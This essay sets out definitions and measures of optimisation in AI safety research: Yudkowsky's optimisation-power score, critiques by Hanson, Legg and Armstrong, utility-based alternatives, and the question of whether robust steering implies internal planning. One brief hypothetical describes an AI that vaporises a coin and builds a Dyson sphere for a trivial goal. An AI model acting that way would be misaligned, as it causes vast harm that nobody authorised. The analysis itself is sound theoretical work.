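# Optimisation in AI safety: how it is defined and measured, and whether it implies internal planning

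## What optimisation means here, and the claim built on it

In AI safety research, optimisation means steering some part of the world into a small set of outcomes from many different starting points. People do it when they run errands, natural selection does it over millions of years, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about machines that might do it very well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in a series of essays in 2008, and researchers have been trying to make it exact ever since. *Defining optimization*, a page by a group that works on the theory of agents, says the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Some researchers nonetheless suspect that anything that steers the world reliably enough must be planning internally.

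### Knowing the destination but not the turns

Yudkowsky's standard illustration, from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), is a drive to the airport. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift from a friend who lives there. She cannot predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but she is confident that it will stop at the airport. She would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

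This prediction is unusual because the visitor can make it without knowing where the drive begins. She only needs to know that the driver wants her to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there. An astronomer predicting where a planet will be next year, by contrast, starts from where things are now and calculates how the solar system will move. Yudkowsky makes the same point with chess. A weak player would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, so the weak player's belief that Kasparov is better affects only the odds she gives on the result.

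One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, although everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will end up, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result without also knowing that he is trying to win. A thermostat is a harder case. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature next Tuesday is easy to predict. The reader who raised this case saw nothing mysterious in the phenomenon and thought it was just what control systems do.

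That objection doesn't stop the airport example from describing optimisation, but it does weaken the inference from optimisation to planning. Although the visitor assumes her friend is a planner, a thermostat contains no planner, so unpredictable actions with a predictable result don't by themselves show planning. An argument from steering to planning needs stronger evidence, such as success in many different environments.

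### Neither the mathematician's sense nor "optimal"

Mathematicians and computer scientists use the word differently. As Alex Flint (2020) explains in *The ground of optimization*, their optimisation problems consist of an objective function to maximise or minimise and a feasible region, the set of values to search. For example, minimising (x − 3)² over all real numbers has the solution x = 3. A computer can find this solution without changing anything in the outside world.

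*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Joar Skalse, 2019) distinguishes the two meanings with two examples. A program that solves linear programs, such as the problem of allocating an airline's planes, is an optimiser in the mathematician's sense, but there is no reason to expect its output to push its surroundings in any particular direction. A simple "tabular" learning agent keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation and takes the action with the best entry. It comes to push its environment in a consistent direction, yet Skalse holds that it runs no optimisation algorithm internally. Picking the best entry in a row is arguably a very small search, but the example still shows that steering the world and solving an optimisation problem are different properties, and that having one does not trivially bring the other.

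Something can be optimised without being optimal. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be recognisable as a vehicle, and shuffling the parts of a working car's air conditioner nearly always makes the car worse. The Corolla is not optimal, because a few arrangements would be faster, safer or cheaper to run. It still counts as optimised, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car.

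### The basic concepts, on a small map

A simplified version of the drive helps define the remaining terms. In it, the car passes three junctions, and at each one the road forks left or right, so the drive can end in eight places, one of which is the airport.

The state space is the set of all configurations a system could be in. If we count only where the car stops, it has eight members here. A preference ordering ranks those states, with ties allowed. Here the airport comes first and the other seven tie for last. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), stresses in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that the ranking doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind. One of his examples is a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater. States rank higher the lower the probe is, although neither the probe nor the crater wants anything.

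The target set is the small set of states a system moves towards. When the measurement starts from a result, the target set is instead all the states that rank at least as high as that result. Altair illustrates this second definition with three coin flips ranked by number of heads. If two coins land heads, the target set is the three sequences with two heads and the one with three, four of the eight possible.

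An observer could cheat by choosing the target afterwards, for example by claiming that a falling rock was aiming for wherever it landed. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that a goal ascribed to a system either help to predict what happens next or allow a shorter description of what has been seen.

How impressive it is to hit a target depends on what would have happened otherwise. The baseline distribution gives the probability of each outcome without the optimiser. For the toy drive, an obvious baseline is a driver who tosses a fair coin at every fork, which gives each ending a probability of one in eight. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power converts the baseline probability of the target set into a number of bits. The visitor's own expectations would not work as a baseline because they already take her friend's competence into account, so the arrival would not be surprising relative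 to them.

Choosing a baseline is often harder than that. Altair imagines a rocket carrying samples back to Earth from a distant planet. An observer who knows nothing might spread the probability evenly over the whole region of space containing both planets. Another, who knows how much fuel the rocket carries, might count only the paths that the fuel allows. The same landing is far more surprising to the first observer than to the second. Altair accepts that there is not always one objective baseline, and that the measurement depends on what the observer wants to measure against.

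A policy is a rule that maps observations or states to actions. The driver's policy determines which way he turns, given the junction and what he has seen so far. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair deliberately uses the word for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent, so calling something a policy assumes nothing about its inner workings.

Three more concepts come from information theory. The first is entropy, which *What is entropy* (2024) explains as the information that people lack about a situation but could in principle learn. Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022) counts it in yes-or-no questions, as in the children's game Guess Who?, where a good question rules out half of the remaining faces. Each halving is one bit. Three such questions settle which of eight equally likely endings has occurred, so the coin-tossing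 driver's destination has an entropy of 3 bits. A thoroughly scrambled Rubik's Cube, with its 43 quintillion or so possible arrangements, has about 65. When the states are not equally likely, the general formula is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all states x and p(x) is the probability of each. A switch that is on 99 times in 100 carries only about 0.08 bits, since someone who guesses "on" will rarely be wrong. The destination of a friend who always reaches the airport carries none.

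KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

P is the distribution of endings when the friend drives, and Q is the coin-tossing baseline. If the friend always reaches the airport, the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If he gets there half the time and otherwise ends up at one particular wrong address, it falls to 2 bits. The formula doesn't include anyone's preferences, so a driver who always ends up at that wrong address also scores 3 bits.

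Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. It equals the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the drive could start from any of four houses, all equally likely, and that each house needs its own sequence of turns to reach the airport. Someone who knows the map and watches the friend's turns can work out which house he started from. This reduces the uncertainty about the house from 2 bits to zero, so the turns and the house share 2 bits. A driver who goes left, right, left wherever he starts is following a blind policy, meaning that his actions are independent of the state of the environment. His turns share no information with the house, and he reaches the airport from at most one house. The friend's destination also shares no information with his starting house, because it is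 always the airport. This is why the visitor can predict the destination but not the turns, which depend on the house.

The last two terms concern what is inside the driver. A world model is information inside a system that can be used to predict the results of possible actions, such as a memory of the street plan. Search, or planning, is a process that takes in a goal and returns a course of action chosen for its expected success in reaching that goal. A system can have a world model without search. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, suggests that a guided missile may use a simple world model to track its target and then steer by fixed formulae, though he is not sure how real missiles work. A typical chess program has both, since it examines many possible moves and scores where each would lead.

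### Behaviour and structure

Everything up to the definition of a policy described what a system brings about. World models and search are part of how it does so, and very different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post from a 2024 research project that Altair led, gives two short programs for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part in the same way. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each item to its proper place among those before it. Both programs return the same ordered list when given the same numbers, so they compute the same mathematical function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs.

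Two methods of addition can differ even more. A program can add two numbers of up to ten digits by carrying, as children learn to, or by looking up the answer in a table of every possible sum, which would need about 10²⁰ entries. The two programs always give the same answers, but they differ in size and may differ in speed. So we can often infer more about a system's structure from its behaviour if we also assume that the system is reasonably small or fast.

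Some writers define an optimiser by its internal structure. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities and scores them against an explicit objective. The paper introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't search. The definition is sensible for the paper's purposes, and Demski's only complaint is that it leaves out powerful systems that steer without searching. But it makes "optimisers search" true by definition. To investigate whether optimisation implies internal search, we have to define it by behaviour, without assuming how the system works inside.

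### The claim

The claim examined here is that a system must contain a world model and a planning process that uses it if the system robustly steers the world into a small target set, across many environments and despite disturbances. This statement is still rough. *Agent structure problem* calls its own version a "pre-formal conjecture", and existing results are narrower. For example, *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves that certain robust policies, modelled as simple finite machines, must share a structural feature.

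Robust steering can require some knowledge of the world without requiring planning, though it is easy to see why it might seem to require both. A driver who reaches the airport from one house may have memorised a route, but one who gets there from any house in any city, despite roadworks and closed bridges, seems to be observing his surroundings and working out what to do. The post on external behaviour gives a small example in which planning is unnecessary. A counter starts at an unknown number, and one of two buttons raises it, but which one varies from run to run. A program of modest size that always brings the counter to the same final value has to store which button does what, which is already a minimal world model. It can then follow a fixed rule, with no planning: if the counter is too low, press the button that raises it; otherwise, press the other.

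Testers mostly judge AI systems by what they do on a limited set of tests, so it matters whether richer environments would also force systems to plan. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, and that a system's internal structure determines what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. If the claim is true, strong performance across sufficiently varied tests would be evidence of an internal planner, which could keep pursuing its target in untested situations by means nobody had seen it use. Otherwise, the same results could come from a collection of separate habits, and would be much weaker evidence of how the system behaves in new situations.

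For some purposes, how a system works internally doesn't matter. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines intelligence by the work a system does rather than how it does it. By this definition, the chess program Stockfish is good at steering because it drives game after game towards checkmate. Likewise, a machine that steers the world into a catastrophe has caused one whether or not it planned to. The claim about internal planning matters earlier, when people have seen a system perform well in tests and must decide whether to trust it elsewhere. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability approach the same decision by examining a network's internal parts directly.

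## Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

Yudkowsky sketched his measure in *Optimization* in September 2008 and gave the details in *Measuring Optimization Power* that October. Readers, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised several objections in the comments, some of which still stand.

### The calculation

The calculation starts from a preference ordering and a measure on the outcomes. *Aiming at the Target*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from that October, writes a small ordering as A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where ~ means indifference. A measure assigns a size to every set of outcomes. We can count the outcomes if the list is finite, but we have to integrate if they vary continuously, as positions and temperatures do.

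We then take the outcome that the system achieved, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high (the target set) and add up their sizes. Dividing by the size of the whole space gives the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. The optimisation power of outcome x is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(all outcomes ranked at least as high as x),

where P is the baseline distribution. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the probabilities are often minute. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

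If the five outcomes above are equally likely, a system that achieves D has a target set of D and E, two-fifths of the space, and scores 1.3 bits. A system that achieves B scores only 0.3 bits, because four of the five outcomes are at least as good, and one that achieves A scores 0 bits. With a million equally likely outcomes and no ties, ten outcomes rank at least as high as the tenth-best. A random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that well, so achieving the tenth-best outcome scores 16.6 bits. The best outcome scores 19.9 bits. Moving from tenth place to first adds 3.3 bits, the same as moving from hundredth place to tenth.

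We can also read the score as a number of attempts, since an outcome worth b bits would take 2ᵇ random draws on average to match. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), complained that it was unclear what "a million random tries" meant. A one-in-a-million outcome takes a million draws on average to match, but a million draws will turn one up only about 63% of the time. On a long list without ties, a single random draw scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is no sign of steering.

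One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, where one is best, one is second-best and six tie for last. A machine that always leaves the puzzle in the best position scores 3 bits. If it solves two such puzzles, the joint result is one of 64 equally likely outcomes and the score is 6 bits, although the machine is no stronger than before. The reader suggested calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "power" for the machine's expected score on a single run. This seems a sensible fix. Using the expected score also allows for bad luck, since a machine that nearly always finds the best position might score 2, 2 and 3 bits in the three runs observed.

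### The choice of baseline

The score depends heavily on P. Suppose the ten best of the million outcomes together had a one-in-four chance of occurring anyway. Achieving the tenth-best would then score 2 bits instead of 16.6, even though the system had done the same thing.

The two main essays describe P differently. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky counts possible states, giving each the same weight. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he uses the probabilities that would hold with no optimisation process present, so the score reflects how surprised an observer would be by the result if she believed there was no such process. The two methods can give very different scores. For example, a reader asked whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. This law of physics says, roughly, that moving bodies take whichever conceivable path minimises a quantity called the action. If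 we count conceivable paths, the score is infinite, because a single path is a vanishingly small share of them. If we calculate P from the laws of motion, the score is zero, because the bodies were certain to take that path.

Building the laws of motion into P is clearly better, but we still don't know how to take the optimiser out. If we remove the driver, the car stays in the drive, so the airport has a probability of zero and the friend's optimisation power is infinite. The friend scored 3 bits on the small map because we compared them with an imagined driver who tossed a coin to choose each turn. If we had imagined a stranger who follows the road signs and finds the airport half the time, the friend would have scored 1 bit.

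Another weakness of counting is that the score changes when we describe the same states differently. Suppose a drive can end at home, at the office, in the park or at the airport, and only the airport is a good outcome. Reaching it scores 2 bits. If we list the airport's three terminals separately, there are six endings, three of them good, and the same drive scores 1 bit. We can restore the old score by giving each terminal a probability of one in twelve, but those probabilities don't come from counting, so we need some other reason to believe them.

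This problem is worse for continuous quantities because there are no discrete outcomes to count. For example, a machine might cut square plates with sides of up to 2 metres, where bigger is better. A plate with 1-metre sides scores 1 bit if all lengths are equally likely, but about 0.4 bits if all areas are equally likely, because three-quarters of the possible areas are at least as large. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson later that October, asked how Yudkowsky proposed to choose a measure when real solutions don't come in discrete units. The essays don't contain a general answer.

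Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to use their own abilities as the baseline when judging a solution. If it comes to mind without effort, it seems likely, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was why so many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, since the programs failed at things any person finds obvious. He called the quantity these people were judging "impressiveness" and considered it more complicated than optimisation power, because defining it requires a good deal of information about humans.

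Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to compute exact scores for real-world problems. He regarded the measure, like exact Bayesian updating, as an ideal that practical methods can only approximate. Four years later, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) still described his proposal as informal and aimed to develop a mathematical version.

### Inferring what a system prefers

The measure also needs a basis for choosing the preference ranking. Yudkowsky considers thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. If one did, it hit a target of one in 2³⁰, which counts as 30 bits of optimisation power. He answers that positing a goal should shorten the description of what has been observed. This requirement draws on Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor, and the description must include the goal itself.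 Stating the supposed mind's goal takes 30 bits, because the goal is the string itself, so the description gets no shorter.

An observer must therefore use some of her evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, and more to infer what it prefers and how powerful it is. She should then be able to predict the rest of the evidence from these inferences.

A coin that always lands heads is easy to predict, but we don't need to suppose that it wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as well. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals works better than a mechanical description in cases like the drive to the airport, where we can predict the destination but not the turns. He accepts that this depends partly on the observer, since a mind that could model human brains the way we model machinery might never need to mention what people want.

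Hanson commented that, without strong assumptions about which preferences are plausible, we could explain any behaviour as pursuing some preference. A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* extended this point, arguing that if we scored a system against every possible goal and kept the highest result, we would conclude that everybody is trying to make sure the laws of physics hold, and succeeding perfectly.

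Yudkowsky's defence was that we can expect preferences to be stable and simple. He replied to Hanson that most things we usefully treat as optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the interval between our observations, and that things of one kind, such as people, often want similar things. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* adds that a sensible observer would think it very unlikely that a lottery wanted 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win on a particular day. This defence works well enough for people and animals but, as another reader pointed out, it is less reassuring for an unfamiliar machine, because our sense of what an intelligent being ought to want comes from ourselves.

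Sometimes no ranking fits. In evolution, for example, one variant of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky doesn't count a population that goes round this circle as optimising. A reader warned him against seeing such circles too readily, giving the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner won't choose the same thing each time, and that isn't inconsistent.

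In other cases we can recognise optimisation with only a vague idea of the goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables turn out to be flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. We could see that the cables were extremely good at carrying electricity without knowing what the aliens used the machinery for.

### From power to intelligence

The formula has no term for time or computation. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, objected that if we leave these out, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. For example, a thief who tries every setting of a four-digit bicycle lock and an owner who remembers the code both reach the one correct setting in 10,000, so both score 13.3 bits.

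The same objection came up in 2012 under *How to measure optimisation power*, and this time someone answered it. The reply was that the score already accounts for the resources used, because a machine that will be smashed in a year, and spends that year on an unfinished search, achieves nothing and scores zero. Similarly, if the owner is coming back in ten minutes, the thief can try only 300 settings at two seconds each, and will most likely leave with the lock still shut. The objector largely gave way, but insisted that somebody has to specify the limits, since otherwise ten minutes of exhaustive search gets one score and ten years of it gets another. That is right, and it means that a score belongs to a particular system with its hardware and deadline, not to an algorithm in the abstract.

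Yudkowsky accounted for resources separately, by distinguishing optimisation power from intelligence. *Optimization* suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By this measure, natural selection is powerful but stupid, because human engineers need vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. Yudkowsky also thought intelligence requires breadth. A beaver builds good dams but can solve only a narrow range of problems, whereas people can learn to work in new fields. He also wanted to allow for creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, which is possible in real life but which a chess score would miss. *Measuring Optimization Power* combines these requirements by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

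Hanson soon objected to the division, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* Yudkowsky conceded that it was "a very naive method". He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but the second is probably much better designed. With random guessing, each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so another 40 bits would take about a trillion times as many. The second mind gained them with only twice as many calculations as the first.

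Hanson preferred the production function from economics, which relates a system's output to each of its inputs. Yudkowsky replied that economists can add up different kinds of inputs because market prices make them comparable, and that someone has to value the inputs before prices can exist. There is no obvious way to quantify what a writer uses when drawing on a thousand memories for one essay. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Such an ordering would leave many pairs of minds unranked, so "efficient" in his definition of intelligence means that the resources used should be taken into account, but there is no agreed unit for measuring them.

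Hanson had also pointed out that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and now has far more optimisation power than Einstein. This example is consistent with the formula, which should give a rich person a high score if money widens the range of things she can bring about. Yudkowsky said much the same about a man who loses his limbs. The man becomes less powerful, and if he can still shape the world as he wishes, he must be very intelligent.

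It is hard to infer intelligence from the score. A reader of *Aiming at the Target* noted that we would need an independent way to value an agent's resources, and asked whether a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people has better resources than a person carrying a lot of powerful weapons. The answer depends on the circumstances and on how intelligent each of them is, but their intelligence is what we were trying to measure.

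### Small targets that are easy to hit

Legg objected that how hard a target is to find depends on the structure of the space. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if everything slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a misleading one. Phil Goetz gave a simple example, which amounts to looking for the point closest to zero when each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 9. The answer is always all zeros, but finding it counts as about 10 bits with three coordinates, where it is one point in a thousand, and almost 100 bits with thirty.

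A reader called Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, every bit must match its neighbours, so only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, and either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings meet that condition, so a song scores lower, even though writing one is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can perform.

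A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same point with subtraction and satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Each problem can be set up so that its only answer is a string of 100 bits, and finding that answer then counts as 100 bits of optimisation power. A schoolchild can do the subtraction, but no known method solves every satisfiability problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's length.

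Yudkowsky replied to Toby that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once and don't notice the work of inventing it. For a solver that can only submit random strings and learn whether each one passes, he argued, the uniform string would be harder to find than a song. Another reader answered that this is a different problem, and that the uniform string would again be much easier if the solver could also learn how close each attempt came.

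With Legg, Yudkowsky distinguished the difficulty of a problem, meaning the effort it seems to take, from the optimisation power and intelligence used to solve it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once and then only had to press a button, but the machine still had to steer each game towards a win. He thought we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection.

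He also used the example of checkers, which a program can now play provably perfectly from the starting position. He argued that if a problem stops needing optimisation once someone has found a mechanical solution, then checkers needs none, a conclusion he meant to be absurd. When readers took it literally, he explained that he regards the checkers program as an optimisation process, the most powerful one possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

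The baseline could take difficulty into account. Someone who has lost her keys looks first in the most likely places, and giving those places more weight would make an obvious solution less surprising. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility but warned that the observer would then be bringing her own intelligence into the problem. Another reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that the conversion would itself solve the problem, because someone who has sorted all the points by desirability only has to pick the first.

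Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but Legg had the stronger argument about what the measure is for. Yudkowsky had offered it as a way to quantify the power of a mind, yet very simple algorithms on modest hardware can get enormous scores. The measure is safer to use for comparing systems that face the same problem with the same baseline, because a higher score then at least means a better result.

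### What a high score is evidence of

Yudkowsky held that highly optimised events are strong evidence of the optimisation processes that produce them. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* said this repeats the fallacy behind p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Yudkowsky's score likewise uses the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one. To decide whether an optimiser was at work, we should compare how likely the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

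The reader accepted that the inference works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. By luck alone, a score between 10 and 11 bits is half as likely as one between 9 and 10, and each higher band is half as likely as the one below it. If an optimiser is equally likely to score in any band, each extra bit doubles the odds that one was present. The objection is therefore correct, and we can address it by saying beforehand how strong an optimiser we expect.

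Armstrong's main criticism in *How to measure optimisation power* was that the score measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that this mismatch is a property of the problem. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply explains why score and value can differ, but the score still doesn't measure value, because it depends on how outcomes are ranked and not on how much better one is than the next. Measuring that difference requires numerical utilities.

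A low score can be just as misleading. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless search for proof that the coin is gone. The score leaves out nearly everything the AI does to the world, because the AI's preferences rank only the state of the coin.

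The measure also leaves out the method used to reach an outcome. *Aiming at the Target* maintains that nobody can drive to the supermarket without planning, since random turns would take a very long time to get there. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that random turns are not the only alternative. He had written a simulated robot that walks over uneven ground and hunts for food without planning, predicting or remembering anything, and he could reach his local supermarket just by knowing what to do at each point along the way. A high score makes it unlikely that a driver turned at random, because random turning is the baseline, but it can't show whether the driver planned the route or followed a habit, since the ranking and the baseline refer only to where the car ends up.

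Repeating the measurement helps to some extent. Yudkowsky told Legg that he calls something an optimisation process only if it reaches the same goal across different occasions, conditions and starting points. The formula takes a single outcome and doesn't include this requirement. On the small map, the driver who always goes left, right, left scores 3 bits, the same as the friend, if he happens to start from the house where those turns are correct. If both men start equally often from each of the four houses, the friend still averages 3 bits and the other driver at most 0.75. But the friend would also average 3 bits if he had never seen a map and carried a card listing the turns from each house.

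## Measures based on utility, entropy and description length

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power uses only the order in which a system ranks outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely without the optimiser and are worth 0, 1 and 100. The middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and the best scores 1.58. If the best outcome were worth only 1.01, the scores would be the same, even though the difference in value between the two would shrink from 99 to 0.01. Alex Altair raised this problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. A system that misses a long tail of far better outcomes seems less impressive than one that misses slightly better ones, but the measure can give both the same score.

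### Scores that use utilities

In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities describe which gambles somebody would accept. Their unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Doubling utilities of 0, 1 and 100 and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 205, which describe the same preferences, so a sound measure should give the same result for both sets.

Altair wanted a score that is positive whenever expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) is rising. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimisers naturally improve themselves. He tentatively divided the growth rate of expected utility by its absolute value. For a baseline distribution p and the distribution pₐ that results from an action a, the equivalent is

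[E(u; pₐ) − E(u; p)] / |E(u; p)|,

where E(u; p) is the expected utility under p. An improvement from 10 to 20 scores 1. If we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement runs from 100 to 110 and scores 0.1. Altair defended a natural zero on the grounds that a system with no resources can't do anything, but he disliked the absolute value and the infinite score at zero. A commenter suggested measuring an agent's gain over the average of its options in standard deviations, which don't depend on the zero point or the unit.

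Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, discuss another formula, which they had devised for an earlier post. Yudkowsky's measure asks how much of the baseline probability lies on outcomes at least as good as x. Theirs asks how much of the baseline's expected utility comes from those outcomes, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome w:

score(x) = −log₂ [Σ′ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w))].

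The lower sum runs over all outcomes y, and the upper sum, Σ′, only over those ranked at least as high as x.

This formula's result doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale, but the formula doesn't solve the original problem. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the middle one of three always scores 0 bits, whether the best is worth 100 or 1.01. The best outcome scores 0.01 bits in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so the system gets less credit for reaching a far better outcome.

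The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel are right that the measure is brittle, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it at all. But they also say that a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily small, and the formula works the other way. If we add an impossible outcome worth minus a million to the list 0, 1 and 100, the score of the best outcome rises from 0.01 bits to 1.58. This is because all the real outcomes are now about equally far above the worst one, so the formula gives nearly the same result as Yudkowsky's.

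### Requirements that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to derive a measure of optimisation the way Claude Shannon derived his measure of information, by listing the properties it should have and finding the formula that has them. Their measure takes as inputs the baseline p, the achieved distribution pₐ and the utility function u.

They wanted the measure to be continuous, so that tiny changes in any of the three don't make the score jump, and to stay the same when the unit of utility or its zero point changes. It should be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, and higher whenever the achieved expected utility is higher, which they call strict monotonicity. Their sixth requirement is convex-linearity. If a system produces one distribution half the time and a different one the rest of the time, its score should be the average of the two distributions'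 scores. The seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

The first six almost determine the answer. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average over outcomes, so each outcome x has a score v(x) of its own. Strict monotonicity means that v ranks all distributions in the same order as u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that agree about every gamble can differ only in their unit and zero point. The score must be zero when nothing has changed, which fixes the zero point at the baseline's expected utility. What remains is

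score = [E(u; pₐ) − E(u; p)] / s,

where s is a positive unit that may depend on the baseline and the preferences. For example, s could be the gap between the best and worst utilities, or the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. The score is then the gain in expected utility, expressed in some chosen unit.

The theorem only describes the measures that satisfy the first six requirements, although *Optimisation Measures* calls it an impossibility result. Saying that none of these measures is interesting is a further judgement, and the two researchers allow that a subtler choice of s might produce an interesting one. Taken literally, the formal requirements do contradict each other, but for a more trivial reason. If we shrink all the utilities towards zero, the score has to stay the same because only the unit is changing, but it has to drop to zero when the utilities all become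 equal. Excluding the case of complete indifference avoids this contradiction.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the achieved distribution, is convex-linear and doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it isn't continuous or strictly monotonic. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. One that gets 0 or 4 with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

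Strict monotonicity may not be desirable. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. We can't expect a single number to measure both how difficult a result is to achieve and how valuable it is.

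### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from the disturbance a system causes, meaning how far it moves the distribution of outcomes from the baseline, whatever anybody wants. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good:

score = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E(u; p′) ≥ E(u; pₐ).

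A system that changes the world drastically for a small gain receives a low score, because a smaller change would have achieved the same gain. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the baseline.

Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely at first. Raising the chance of the good one to 90% scores 0.74 bits, raising it to 99% scores 2.33 bits, and making it certain scores infinity. The last score is infinite because the formula puts the baseline first in the KL divergence, which is infinite when the second distribution rules out something the baseline allows. With the order reversed, certainty would score 1 bit.

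The same example shows why the measure isn't convex-linear. A system that guarantees the good outcome half the time, and otherwise leaves things alone, produces it 75% of the time and scores 0.21 bits, not the average of infinity and zero. The score for a distribution therefore can't be expressed as an average of scores for individual outcomes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how much a particular success counts.

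Altair, who had by then moved away from his own 2012 proposal, argued in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* that optimisation has nothing to do with utility functions, and that maximising one is a special case with extra structure. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl moves up an ordering of states without any comparison of gambles. Agents need utilities when they have to choose between gambles. For example, a driver choosing between a fast road that is sometimes closed and a slow one that never is has to know how much worse it is to miss a flight than to arrive a little late.

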